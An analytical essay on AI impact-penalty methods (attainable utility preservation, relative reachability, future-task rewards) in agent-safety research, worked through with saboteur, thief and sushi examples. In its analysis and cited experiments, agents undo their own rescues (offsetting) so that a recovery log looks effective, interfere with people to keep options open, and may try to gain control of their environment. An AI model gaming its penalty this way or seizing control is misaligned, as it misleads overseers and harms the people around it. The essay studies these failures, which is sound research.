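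*Attainable Utility Preservation* mentions a close parallel, in which a car that stays on the road incurs a penalty at every moment for not crashing under the stepwise inaction baseline. The essay attributes this to how inaction is defined for the car, and suggests that a better default policy would fix it. The obvious default for a car is to keep following the road, but it's harder to say what the default should be for a robot holding a door against somebody.

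### What the scaling term does

With only one auxiliary goal, the full formula can't be applied at the last moment, because its scaling term, which is what the robot could attain after waiting, is 0. Turner and colleagues require that term to be positive.

Adding a second auxiliary goal avoids the division by zero. Suppose that goal is watering a plant, which is also worth 1 and which the saboteur doesn't affect. At the last moment the scaling term is 0 + 0.9 = 0.9, so the scaled penalty is 0.9/0.9 = 1. One step earlier the scaled penalty is 0.09/(0.81 + 0.9), or about 0.053. Scaling has increased the ratio of the late-prevention penalty to the early-prevention penalty from 10 to about 19.

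With more goals, the robot can be penalized more for saving the machine than for destroying other things itself. Suppose there are 30 auxiliary goals of this kind and 20 of them need the machine. Saving it at the last moment gives a scaled penalty of 20/10 = 2. If the robot instead let the saboteur carry on and destroyed everything that the other ten goals depend on, its scaled penalty would be 10/10 = 1. The scaled penalty for a loss can't exceed 1, because the agent can't lose more than it would have had, but the penalty for a gain has no such limit and rises with the amount the saboteur was about to destroy.

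This extreme is unlikely with the auxiliary goals that Turner and colleagues used. They gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1, so the robot could still collect some reward in a workshop full of broken machines, and the scaling term would not fall close to zero. The extreme would be more likely if a designer instead chose a few meaningful goals, such as making widgets with the equipment.

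### Looking further ahead

Early prevention carries a low penalty only when the agent's action is compared with a single step of inaction. Turner and colleagues treat this one-step comparison as a flaw, because an agent can also avoid the penalty for harmful actions by acting early. They instead use the longer simulation mentioned earlier, which compares acting and then doing nothing for several steps with doing nothing throughout.

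In the machine example, the machine breaks if the robot does nothing throughout. At the point of comparison, a robot that stopped the saboteur could use the machine immediately, which is worth 1, while a robot that did nothing could never use it. The penalty is therefore 1 whether the robot acts at the last moment or one step earlier.

Krakovna and colleagues point out that a comparison at a single later step misses anything that happens after it. They take a discounted average over all later steps instead:

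$$RV_x(s_t)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,V_x(s_{t+k})$$

Here $s_{t+k}$ is the state after k more steps of doing nothing. With γ = 0.9 throughout, a robot that acts k steps before the last moment receives a penalty of $0.1+0.9^{k+1}$.

| When the robot stops the saboteur | One-step comparison | Comparison nine steps later | Discounted average | Decrease-only version of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
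| Last moment | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| One step earlier | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Ten steps earlier | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0 |

So a more careful account of delayed effects removes most of the reduction in penalty for acting early. The robot can still keep its penalty low by acting long before the sabotage, but it would need to know about the saboteur by then.

### A burst pipe, a necklace and a chase

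None of these numbers depends on what the saboteur wants. The penalty at the last moment would be 0.9 whether he was being paid a fortune or doing it for fun. If a burst pipe were about to flood the machine and the robot could shut the valve in one step, the penalty would also be 0.9. The penalty depends on how much the robot gains compared with waiting, not on what the saboteur loses, so AUP doesn't protect an attacker's attainable utility as such.

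Suppose instead that a thief is about to pocket the owner's necklace, which the robot has no use for, and the auxiliary goals concern only the machine and the plant. The robot can attain 0.9 on each goal whether it spends this step stopping the thief or doing nothing, so the penalty for stopping him is 0 under both the absolute-change and decrease-only rules. The thief loses the necklace if the robot stops him, but neither rule counts his options. A penalty that did would give the robot a reason to let him keep it.

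A zero penalty does little to help the owner, because the robot's decision then depends on the task reward. *Attainable Utility Preservation* also warns that effects far from the agent may not show up in its auxiliary values. If the robot could prevent a burglary across town with a phone call, AUP would probably also be neutral about whether it made the call.

The exact zero depends on the goals ignoring the necklace. Turner and colleagues' random goals assign different rewards to a room with a necklace and the same room without one, so stopping the thief would usually change some of the values a little.

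Stopping someone can also reduce the value of the robot's own options. Say the thief runs off with the necklace, and each step of the chase takes the robot one step further from the machine. Using the machine is worth 0.9 if the robot waits next to it, but only 0.81 if the robot takes one step after the thief, because it then has to walk back first. Even a decrease-only penalty counts this loss, and over a five-step chase the penalties add up to 0.37. The absolute-change rule adds another 0.37 on the way back, because it also penalizes the gain from each step towards the machine.

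Turner and colleagues found the same effect in experiments that involved no thief. When γ was low, the agent incurred a substantial penalty just for moving, because its auxiliary values depended so much on its immediate surroundings. This penalty is no larger when a robot is chasing a thief than when it is running for another reason.

Damage along the way counts as well. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, tested a decrease-only variant of AUP in small grid worlds based on an old Chinese story, in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. Their penalty averages only the losses:

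$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|\min\big(0,\;Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big)\big|$$

The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square and lost 0.01 per step. In one layout, a vat with a person inside stood on the shortest route to the goal. Without an impact penalty, the agent rescued the person in 98.7% of episodes, but only because smashing the vat was a shortcut. With the penalty, it smashed the vat and rescued the person in 0.3% of episodes.

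A robot that has to break down a door to reach a saboteur is in much the same position as in the vat example, although the person in the vat isn't an attacker. Without the penalty on gains, the robot is no longer penalized for saving the machine, but breaking the door still counts as a loss.

Tong and colleagues brought the rescue rate back up to 99.8% by adding a reward for improving the other person's situation, which the agent estimated by applying its own auxiliary values to that person's position. The reward now includes other people's options, and nothing in the added term would stop the agent from rescuing a saboteur who had fallen into a vat.

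### Reachable states

The main alternative to AUP in these experiments is relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues developed after finding a fault in a simpler measure. The simpler measure penalized the agent according to how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. Any irreversible action made returning impossible, so the agent received the maximum penalty whether it had broken one vase or a hundred.

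Relative reachability looks at every state instead. The reachability of state y from state x is

$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y under policy π, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor. If $\gamma_r$ is 1, this is just the best chance of ever getting there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over the set of all states, S:

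$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

As written, this penalty is decrease-only, but it may not be neutral about the saboteur, because the set of all states includes those in which the machine is broken.

A workshop has 20 states if each state records only which of ten places the robot is in and whether the machine works. In this example, $\gamma_r$ is 1 and the penalty is based on comparing one step of acting with one step of waiting. If the robot waits at the last moment, it can reach the ten states with a broken machine. If it stops the saboteur, it can reach the ten with a working machine, and also the other ten if it can break the machine itself. In that case, it can still reach every state it could have reached by waiting, so the penalty is 0.

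If the robot is too weak to break the machine and nobody else will, stopping the saboteur puts the ten broken-machine states permanently out of reach. The decrease-only penalty is 10/20 = 0.5. Under the absolute-change rule it would be 1, because the robot has also gained ten states. Acting one step earlier doesn't help here, since the robot loses the same ten states and the penalty is 0.5 under either rule.

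The result is rather perverse, because a robot that could wreck the machine incurs no decrease-only penalty for protecting it, while a harmless robot does. The same thing can happen with AUP's random auxiliary goals, because some of them will assign higher rewards to a broken machine than to a working one. A decrease-only penalty is reliably neutral about sabotage only if the sabotage would serve none of the auxiliary goals.

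### What the gridworld tests compared

Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five small levels. Leaving aside the off-switch level and the one in which the agent rescues a vase, the other three are about ordinary side effects:

- In *Options*, a crate stands in the way, and the quickest route pushes it into a corner from which nobody can get it out.
- In *Damage*, a person paces back and forth across the route and disappears if the agent bumps into them.
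- In *Interference*, a pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent can block it.

The agent could move in four directions or do nothing, for at most 20 steps. It earned 1 for reaching the goal. The researchers subtracted 2 from its performance score if it caused the side effect, but the agent never observed that penalty. In each trial they drew 30 random auxiliary goals, set λ to 0.67, and trained the agent for 6,000 episodes. The agent explored at random for the first 4,000. They then compared this learner with several planning agents, each with one design choice changed. The planning agents had perfect models of the level and looked nine steps ahead.

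An agent with no penalty pushed the crate into the corner and bumped into the person. AUP, its decrease-only variant and relative reachability all avoided both side effects and left the pallet alone, so penalising gains made no difference to the outcome on these three levels. AUP did better than its decrease-only variant only on the off-switch level, which relative reachability also failed. Relative reachability failed the vase level as well, because of its baseline.

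Krakovna and colleagues tried both rules with both measures and got similar results. In a level much like Options, relative reachability and attainable utility came close to the best possible score with any baseline. In another level, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, and the agent is supposed to leave it on the belt. There too, counting gains in the penalty made little difference to whether the agent left the sushi alone.

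The tests therefore give a designer worried about saboteurs little reason to penalise gains, apart from the off-switch. They don't show how any of these agents would treat a saboteur, because none of the levels has one.

Interference is the closest test to this case, but it rewards the opposite of what the machine's owner would want. The agent passes if it lets the pallet go by, on the grounds that a robot shouldn't get in the way of people's work. The same agents would also let the pallet go by if it were a saboteur's trolley on its way to the machine. The only AUP variant that blocked the pallet used the starting-state baseline, and the researchers counted the blocking as a failure.

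### Later versions of AUP

Designers have since changed most of the formula, but the absolute value has survived. The first big test outside tiny grids came from Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. They used SafeLife, a game in which patterns of living cells grow, move and die, and the agent can disturb them just by walking past. Their version of the reward is

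$$R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i^*(s,a)-Q_i^*(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

It averages the changes and has no scaling term, so it avoids the division by zero but still has the last-moment penalty. If the machine were the only auxiliary goal and λ were at its final value of 0.1, stopping the saboteur would lower the reward by 0.09 at the last moment and by 0.009 one step earlier.

One auxiliary goal was enough in SafeLife. The researchers produced it by letting the agent wander at random for 100,000 steps and training a small network to compress what it saw into a single number. In the hardest task, where cells appeared at random, the AUP agent earned 111% of the reward and caused 39% of the side effects of the same learner without a penalty. In another task, it eliminated only a quarter of the side effects. When the researchers raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving.

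The experiment doesn't assume or model another agent, so it offers no direct evidence about attackers. But its side-effect score measures how far the green patterns end up from where they would have been if the agent had done nothing. Saving a green pattern that stray cells were about to overrun would therefore count as a side effect, just as destroying a pattern would.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, adapts AUP for an assistant that can't observe everything. He also keeps the absolute difference, but he defines inaction as leaving the world exactly as it is. Suppose an auxiliary utility is 1 if the machine works and 0 if it doesn't. It starts at 1. Stopping the saboteur keeps it at 1, a change of 0, while letting him carry on lowers it to 0, a change of 1. Stopping him would then be rewarded in the sense used here, even with the absolute value. However,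 Nayebi ranks deference to a human above this penalty, so the assistant would first wait for permission, which is fine if the human answers before the machine breaks.

For present-day systems, the clearest descendant is *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, which replaces the agent's own attainable utilities with scores from a panel of overseers, such as smaller language models. The penalty for action a is

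$$\Delta(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)\big|$$

where $q_i$ is an overseer's score and $a_0$ is a cautious baseline action. There is no scaling term, because an algorithm adjusts the weight as it goes along, raising it after a harmful outcome and lowering it after harmless ones. In tests on coding tasks and text-based games, the rate of violations stayed close to the targets that the researchers had set.

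Because the penalty uses absolute values, when the scores come from overseers, the more strongly they approve of stopping the saboteur, the larger the penalty for doing it. Suppose ten overseers score actions from 0 to 1, and the baseline is to do nothing. They all give 0.2 to standing by while the saboteur breaks the machine, 0.9 to stopping him, and 0 to handing him a bigger hammer. The penalty is then 10 × 0.7 = 7 for stopping him and 10 × 0.2 = 2 for handing him the hammer.

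Adjusting the weight wouldn't reliably correct this, because the method assumes that the baseline action never causes a loss. If the robot stood by, the algorithm would record no harm and lower the weight slightly. After enough steps without recorded harm, the weight might be low enough for the robot to stop a saboteur, but a different kind of violation would raise it again.

The penalty for stopping the saboteur depends on which action the designer picks as $a_0$. The text-based games had no do-nothing action, so the researchers used the available action with the fewest ethical violations. If that action were stopping the saboteur, the penalty for it would be 0.

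## A diner's meal and a saboteur's target under the future-task penalty

Some auxiliary rewards give an agent a reason to stop a saboteur, but they also give it a reason to take a sandwich away from someone about to eat it. In their 2020 paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues found this problem in the simplest version of their method and fixed it. The fix removes the agent's reason to take the sandwich, but also its reason to stop the saboteur.

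### Drawing a future task

The method treats the agent's present task as the first of two. The second task is unknown, and it starts from whatever state the first one leaves behind, because nobody resets the room in between. At each step, the agent works out an auxiliary reward as follows:

1. It supposes that the present task ends now. If the task really has ended, this counts in full. Otherwise it counts with probability 1 − γ, which treats the discount factor γ as the chance that the task continues.
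2. It draws a possible future task, i, from a distribution F. The task is to reach one particular goal state, and every state is equally likely to be the goal.
3. It estimates how well it could do that task from where it is. Reaching the goal earns 1, multiplied by γ for each step on the way.
4. It averages over the possible tasks, multiplies by a weight β, and adds the result to its task reward.

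As a formula, this is

$$V_i^*(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big],\qquad r_{\text{aux}}(s)=\beta\,D(s)\sum_i V_i^*(s)\,F(i)$$

Here s is the current state, $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps from s to the goal by the best route, and D is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ if it hasn't. An unreachable goal is worth 0. Breaking a vase makes every goal that requires an intact vase unreachable, so it lowers the sum.

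Krakovna and colleagues argue that goals with a reward of either 1 or 0 cover a wide range of tasks despite looking crude, because an agent that spares two vases for two simple tasks can also do a more complicated task that needs both vases.

### Why the agent takes the meal

Once a person eats a sandwich, any future task that needs it becomes impossible. An agent with this auxiliary reward therefore gains by taking the sandwich away before the person can eat it, even if its current task has nothing to do with food.

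Krakovna and colleagues call this an interference incentive, and they define it by asking what the agent would do if it had no task at all. Let π′ be the baseline policy, meaning the default course of action, such as doing nothing. Set the task reward to zero everywhere, so that only the auxiliary reward is left. The value of a policy π is then

$$W_\pi(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,r_{\text{aux}}(s_k)\Big]$$

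An agent has an interference incentive if some policy has a higher W than π′ from the starting state. An agent that nobody has asked to do anything should have no reason to depart from the default.

The paper's smallest example has two states, x₀ and x₁. The agent starts in x₀. Action a moves it to x₁, and it can't return. Action b keeps it in x₀. The default policy always chooses a. We can think of x₀ as a full plate and x₁ as an empty one. By default the diner eats, and b is whatever the agent does to prevent that.

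There are two possible future goals, a full plate and an empty plate, with probabilities F(0) and F(1). While the plate is full, the full-plate goal is worth 1 and the empty-plate goal, which is one step away, is worth γ. Once the plate is empty, they are worth 0 and 1. Over time this gives

$$W_{\text{default}}=r_{\text{aux}}(x_0)+\gamma\beta F(1)$$

$$W_{\text{interfere}}=r_{\text{aux}}(x_0)+\gamma\beta\big(F(0)+\gamma F(1)\big)$$

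The agent scores higher by interfering whenever F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1). With γ = 0.9 and equally likely goals, it scores 0.95β if it keeps the plate full and 0.545β if it lets the diner eat. A designer who adjusted only the probabilities would have to make the empty plate at least ten times as likely a goal as the full one to remove the incentive to interfere.

The same two states could describe a working machine and a broken one, with a saboteur in place of the diner. Protecting the machine would then score 0.95β, and standing by 0.545β.

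### The reference agent

The repaired method adds a second, imaginary agent. This reference agent follows the default policy from the very beginning, for as many steps as the real agent has taken, so the method uses the initial inaction baseline. Suppose the real agent is now in state s and the reference agent is in state s′. Both then head for the same future goal by the best route. Whichever arrives first waits for the other, and the real agent gets its reward only when both are there:

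$$V_i^*(s,s')=\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\,N_i(s'))}\big]$$

In a deterministic world, where each action has only one possible result, this is the smaller of the two agents' values:

$$V_i^*(s,s')=\min\big(V_i^*(s),\,V_i^*(s')\big)$$

For example, if the real agent is two steps from the goal and the reference agent is five steps away, the credit is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The real agent gets no extra credit for being closer. If the real agent is five steps away and the reference agent is two, the credit is again 0.59, but the real agent would have had 0.81 if it had done nothing. The agent is therefore penalized for losses but not rewarded for gains, which in a deterministic world creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

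By default, the diner eats the sandwich. The reference agent can then never complete a task that needs the sandwich, so the real agent gets no credit for that task even if it is holding it.

Krakovna and colleagues prove in their Proposition 2 that this removes interference incentives from every deterministic world: for any policy π, $W_\pi(s_0)\le W_{\pi'}(s_0)$. At any moment and for any future task, the real agent's credit is γ raised to the larger of the two distances. The larger distance is at least the reference agent's, so the credit is at most $\gamma^{N_i(s')}$. An agent that had followed the default would be in the same state as the reference agent, so it would receive exactly that amount. Since no policy can beat the default on any task at any moment, none can beat it on the weighted sum.

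In the plate example, keeping the plate full now earns nothing for the full-plate goal, because the reference agent's plate is empty. It earns only γ for the empty-plate goal, because the plate would still have to be emptied. The score for interfering falls from 0.95β to 0.5β, slightly below the default's 0.545β. Proposition 2 allows a tie with the default but doesn't guarantee one.

The proof also requires that the real agent's actions not change the reference agent's path. If a designer kept this form of reward but restarted the reference agent from the real agent's previous state at every step, saving the sandwich would mean the next reference agent started with a sandwich too, and the credit for sandwich tasks would rise again.

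### When chance is involved

In a random world, doing nothing can lead to different outcomes. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent in a room that a person may enter, with a 10% chance that the person knocks over a vase. They want the agent to leave the person alone in that 10% of cases and to avoid breaking the vase in the other 90%.

The formula for the random case doesn't achieve this, because it draws random events for the reference agent separately from those for the real agent. Suppose a future task needs the vase, which is one step away, and the person has come in and is about to knock it over. If the real agent lets that happen, its credit for this task is 0. If it steps in, its vase stays intact. The reference agent also has an intact vase in nine draws out of ten, so the credit is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which again gives the real agent an incentive to interfere.

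The same would be true of a saboteur. If q is the chance that he turns up, a robot that sees him and stops him gets 0.9(1 − q). That is 0.81 for a saboteur who comes one night in ten, 0.09 for one who comes nine nights in ten, and 0 for one who always comes. A robot with this reward would stop unexpected intruders but ignore regular ones.

The proposed solution is to make random events turn out the same way for both agents, which in a simulation means using the same random seed. If the person knocks over the vase in the real agent's world, he also knocks it over in the reference agent's world, so the real agent gains nothing by stepping in. Outside a simulation, there is no seed to copy. Victoria Krakovna, the paper's lead author, discussed this in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, and didn't find the solution very satisfying.

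The interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out another gap. The definition specifies which policy should be best when the agent has no task, but it doesn't rank the others. An agent with a task has to depart from the default somehow, and without a ranking there is no way to tell which departures are worse. Krakovna agreed and called her definition the best precise one she could come up with, though not the final answer.

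### The same numbers for both cases

Both cases assume a deterministic world with one future task. In the first, the task requires a sandwich that a diner is about to eat. In the second, it requires a machine that a saboteur is about to break. In both, the agent can attain 0.9 on the task if it acts and 0 if it does nothing, and 0.1 is deducted for acting. The table omits β and the probability of the task, which are the same in both cases.

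| | Take the meal | Let the diner eat | Stop the saboteur | Let him break the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's attainable value | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Reference agent's attainable value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Credit without a baseline | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Credit with a baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Credit with a baseline, less the cost | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |

Without the baseline, the future-task term rewards both taking the meal and stopping the saboteur. With the baseline, the term is 0 for both, so the 0.1 deducted for acting makes the agent do neither. Changing the term's weight, β, doesn't make the agent treat the two cases differently. Without the baseline, it acts in both if β is greater than 1/9 and in neither if β is smaller. With the baseline, it acts in neither at any β, because the term being weighted is 0.

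The formula gives the same result in both cases because it contains only distances to goals. It has no term for who owns the sandwich or who gave permission to smash the machine. Every number in the table would stay the same if the diner had stolen the sandwich from a colleague, or if the man with the hammer owned the machine and had decided to scrap it.

A designer could give some future tasks more weight than others, which Krakovna suggested on AXRP as one way to bring in human preferences. Suppose machine tasks count ten times as much as sandwich tasks, there is no baseline, and acting subtracts 1 from the agent's reward. Stopping the saboteur then gives 9 − 1 = 8, while taking the sandwich gives 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. The agent stops the saboteur and leaves the diner alone, as the designer wants. But it would also stop the owner from scrapping the machine, because the weight represents how much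 the machine matters, and that is the same whether the saboteur or the owner destroys it.

An owner can still get the agent to protect something by rewarding protection in the task. If an agent with the baseline gains 0.2 and loses 0.1 by stopping a saboteur, it will stop him. The future-task method is much better here than attainable utility preservation, which would have added a penalty of 0.9 for stopping him at the last moment.

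### Sushi, vases, boxes and coins

Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds, where the agent can move in four directions or stay put and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal.

- *Sushi* is the conveyor-belt level mentioned earlier. The agent's fastest route leaves the dish alone, and the customer eats it. A longer route pushes it off the belt, which counts as interference.
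- In *Vase*, a vase stands on the shortest route, and the agent can go around it.
- *Box* closely resembles the Options level described earlier. The agent can keep the box out of the corner by taking a slightly longer route, but it can't restore the starting state either way.
- In *Soko-coin*, based on the puzzle game Sokoban, the agent has to collect two or three coins with as many boxes in the way. It can get the coins faster by shoving boxes into places where they stay stuck. The coins disappear when it collects them, so even a careful agent has to do something irreversible.

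The researchers compared an agent with no auxiliary reward to agents with one of three kinds: a reward for being able to return to the starting state (reversibility), the future-task reward without a baseline, and the future-task reward with one. All the agents learned by trial and error. The future-task agents sampled ten possible tasks at a time. To estimate what would happen by default, they used their experience of staying put, and assumed nothing would change in states where they hadn't tried it. For each method, the researchers chose the largest β that still let the agent do its task.

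They computed the future-task reward exactly where they could, and also trained a small neural network to approximate it. The exact method ran out of memory on Soko-coin with three boxes. The table gives the average number of interferences per episode for Sushi, and of side effects per episode for the other environments, at the end of training.

| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
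|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, no baseline, network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, baseline, network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact agent with no baseline took the sushi in every episode, and the one with a baseline never did. With the neural network, the baseline cut interference from 0.64 to 0.05. The baseline made no difference in the other worlds, where nothing changes unless the agent changes it.

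The reversibility agent also left the sushi alone, but only because of how the level works. The agent can never return to the starting state, so its auxiliary reward is always 0. Krakovna said on AXRP that this was an artefact, and that one would expect a reversibility reward to cause interference.

The agent with no baseline went out of its way to keep the sushi from the customer. If the belt were carrying a machine part to a saboteur, the agent's owner would probably want that behaviour, but the repaired agent would walk past. This is a prediction from the formula, since the experiments included no saboteur. The reviewers of Krakovna and colleagues' paper noted other limits, including that the grid worlds were simple and the method had been worked out only for deterministic worlds and all-or-nothing goals.

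Newer work on language-model agents hasn't filled the gap. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied these agents' side effects at evaluation time. They test whether an agent takes risky actions with simulated tools, whether a model recognises a risky sequence of actions, and whether an agent will carry out an explicitly harmful task. An agent could do well on all three tests and still not intervene when someone else causes harm.

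### Is the neutral agent at fault?

One of those reviewers also objected that in many settings doing nothing could be about the worst thing to do. The paper's reply is that a default needn't be safe, because the agent doesn't cause what happens by default. On this view, the saboteur broke the machine, so a penalty for the agent's side effects shouldn't count it.

Krakovna defended the same position in the comments on *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), a forum post she published under her nickname. A reader, adamShimi, pointed out that what happens by default is sometimes what should happen and sometimes what shouldn't, such as a pedestrian's death, and asked whether an impact measure should treat the two cases differently. Krakovna answered that specifying what should happen usually requires human input about the particular environment,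 and that impact measures are generally designed to avoid needing such input. She compared doing nothing to never being deployed. If someone dies while the agent is undeployed, the death isn't part of the agent's impact. She also suspected that some of the opposing intuition came from the phrase "killing someone by not doing something", because "killing" already implies responsibility.

This seems right for a robot that mops the floor, but it is less convincing for one bought to replace a night watchman, who would have stopped the saboteur if the robot had never been deployed. *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* describes the future-task method as a comparison with a world in which nobody ever turned the agent on. But the reference agent in the formula is present and idle, in a workshop that no longer has a watchman. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for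 Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, mention this difference in a footnote, because an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings. The difference changes the result here, because standing by loses nothing compared with the idle robot but loses 0.9 compared with the watchman.

Lindner and colleagues also think the baseline should represent a policy under which the AI system harms neither its environment nor itself, and so reject the idea that a default needn't be safe. They would like an agent to be free to do unexpected good as well. Their example is an agent that, while doing something else, finds a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost. The future-task reward with a baseline would neither forbid nor encourage this, and if there were any cost at all, the agent would leave the carbon dioxide where it was. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced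 the game of growing cells, contains a related warning that the stepwise inaction baseline may make agents inclined to do nothing "precisely when safety demands that they act".

The case for neutrality is stronger when one considers what an agent without it would do. In a comment added to the AXRP transcript, Krakovna says that an agent with an interference incentive may try to gain control of its environment, to keep it stable and stop people from eliminating options. People eliminate options whenever they eat lunch, sell a car or throw away old letters. An agent that guarded against sabotage by preventing anyone from eliminating any option would be much more disruptive than most saboteurs, and a capable one could be dangerous.

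Krakovna also described a reasonable division of labour in the same interview. The task reward specifies what the agent should do, and the impact measure specifies what it should not do. Stopping a saboteur is something to do, so it falls under the task reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* similarly describes the baseline in this literature as a reference point for measuring impact, not as a standard for judging how well an agent performs.

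Neutrality therefore seems to be the most we should expect from a penalty based only on options. It becomes a failure when a designer relies on that penalty to make the agent behave decently in general. Designers turned to impact penalties because they couldn't list every vase the agent might break. They can't list every kind of sabotage in the task reward either, but they may not need to. A small task reward for alerting the owner whenever someone is about to do something irreversible to the equipment would usually be enough, since the auxiliary reward gives the agent little or no incentive to stay silent. If the man with the hammer turns out to be a contractor, the owner can tell the robot to leave him alone.

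## A guard that stops a theft and then returns the loot

An owner can make stopping thieves the robot's task. The robot will then act if the task reward is larger than the impact penalty. But the penalty may still matter after the robot has collected its reward, which can give it a reason to undo what it has just done. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting and tested for it with a vase in their 2018 paper.

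### A vase on a conveyor belt

In the test, a vase travels along a conveyor belt and breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 for taking the vase off the belt. The episode lasts 20 steps, so the agent has time left after the rescue and should do nothing with it. Some agents instead put the vase back on the belt, where it broke.

This happened with the initial inaction baseline. If the agent had done nothing since the beginning, the vase would have broken, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. It keeps its reward of 50 whatever happens next, and putting the vase back ends the penalties. The agent lost no reward by moving in this level, so even a tiny penalty was worth avoiding. The researchers tried eight values of the weight β, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the best one for each penalty, but this didn't prevent offsetting.

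With the starting-state and stepwise inaction baselines, the agents left the vase in safety. With the initial inaction baseline, the result depended on the measure:

| Measure, with the initial inaction baseline | Decrease-only penalty | Absolute-change penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, discounted | Puts the vase back | Puts the vase back |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted | Leaves it in safety | Puts the vase back |
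| Attainable utility, discounted | Mixed results | Puts the vase back |

Krakovna and colleagues put the mixed results down to the learning process, which probably hadn't settled.

The exception in the second row has the same explanation as the case of the robot that could protect the machine without a penalty because it was strong enough to wreck it. When distance doesn't matter, an agent that has rescued the vase hasn't lost access to any state, since it could still put the vase back and let it break. It therefore has no reason to undo the rescue. With discounting, the states with a broken vase are a few steps further away, which counts as a small loss. An absolute-change penalty also counts the agent's new access to states with an intact vase.

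Turner and colleagues built a similar level, with a reward of 1 for pushing the vase to safety. AUP and its decrease-only variant, which both use the stepwise baseline, left the vase alone. When the researchers changed only AUP's baseline, to initial inaction, the agent rescued the vase and then pushed it back. *Attainable Utility Preservation* compares this to making a car and then tearing it to pieces.

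### Stolen goods in place of the vase

Stolen goods can take the place of the vase. A thief is leaving with goods worth 8 to him and 8 to their owner, and a guard robot earns 10, once, for recovering them. It can then keep them from the thief or lose 1 by handing them back to him. (If the guard earned 10 for every recovery, it would have a reason to hand the goods back and recover them again even without a penalty.) The penalty is decrease-only, has a weight of 1, and counts the returns of both the owner and the thief. For now, it applies once, at the end of the shift.

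The initial inaction baseline compares the outcome with a world in which the thief got away. If the guard keeps the goods from the thief, he is 8 worse off. The owner is 8 better off, but that gain doesn't count, so the penalty is 8 and the guard's total is 10 − 8 = 2. If the guard stops the thief and then gives him the goods, everyone ends up where they would have been without the guard, so the penalty is 0 and the total is 10 − 1 = 9. The guard therefore stops the thief, collects its reward and gives him the loot.

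Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the guard stops the thief and doesn't return the loot. Taking the goods leaves the thief 8 worse off than if the guard had done nothing at that step, so the guard gets 10 − 8 = 2. From then on, doing nothing leaves the goods where they are. Handing them back to the thief would subtract 1 from the guard's total without canceling the earlier penalty of 8. It would also take 8 from the owner, which the penalty counts as a new loss, so the total would fall to −7.

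More generally, let T be the task reward, G what the goods are worth to the thief, c the cost of handing them back, and β the weight of the penalty. Under the initial inaction baseline the guard's totals are

$$\text{keep}=T-\beta G,\qquad \text{hand back}=T-c$$

and it prefers to hand the goods back whenever βG > c. The task reward cancels out of this comparison, so paying the guard more doesn't help. With a reward of 1,000 it would get 992 for keeping the goods from the thief and 999 for returning them.

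Lowering β helps, but it would have to be below 1/8. The guard would then lose less than 1 for breaking something worth 8 to a passer-by, so the penalty would do little to prevent the ordinary damage it was meant for. Raising c would also work. If the thief has fled across the city and returning the goods would lower the guard's score by 9, the guard keeps them. It is more likely to return them if the thief waits nearby.

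The two guards also differ when the task's reward is only 5. Under the stepwise baseline, stopping the thief would give 5 − 8 = −3, so the guard stands by. Under the initial inaction baseline, keeping the goods from him would also give −3, but stopping him and then giving the goods back to him gives 5 − 1 = 4, so the guard does that. The owner loses the goods either way, but a log that recorded only recoveries would make the second guard look much more effective than the first.

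An absolute-change penalty makes the outcome worse under both baselines, because it adds the owner's gain of 8 to the thief's loss of 8. With a reward of 10, stopping the theft and leaving the goods with the owner would give 10 − 16 = −6. The guard with the initial inaction baseline still gets 9 by returning the goods to the thief, and the guard with the stepwise baseline no longer stops the thief.

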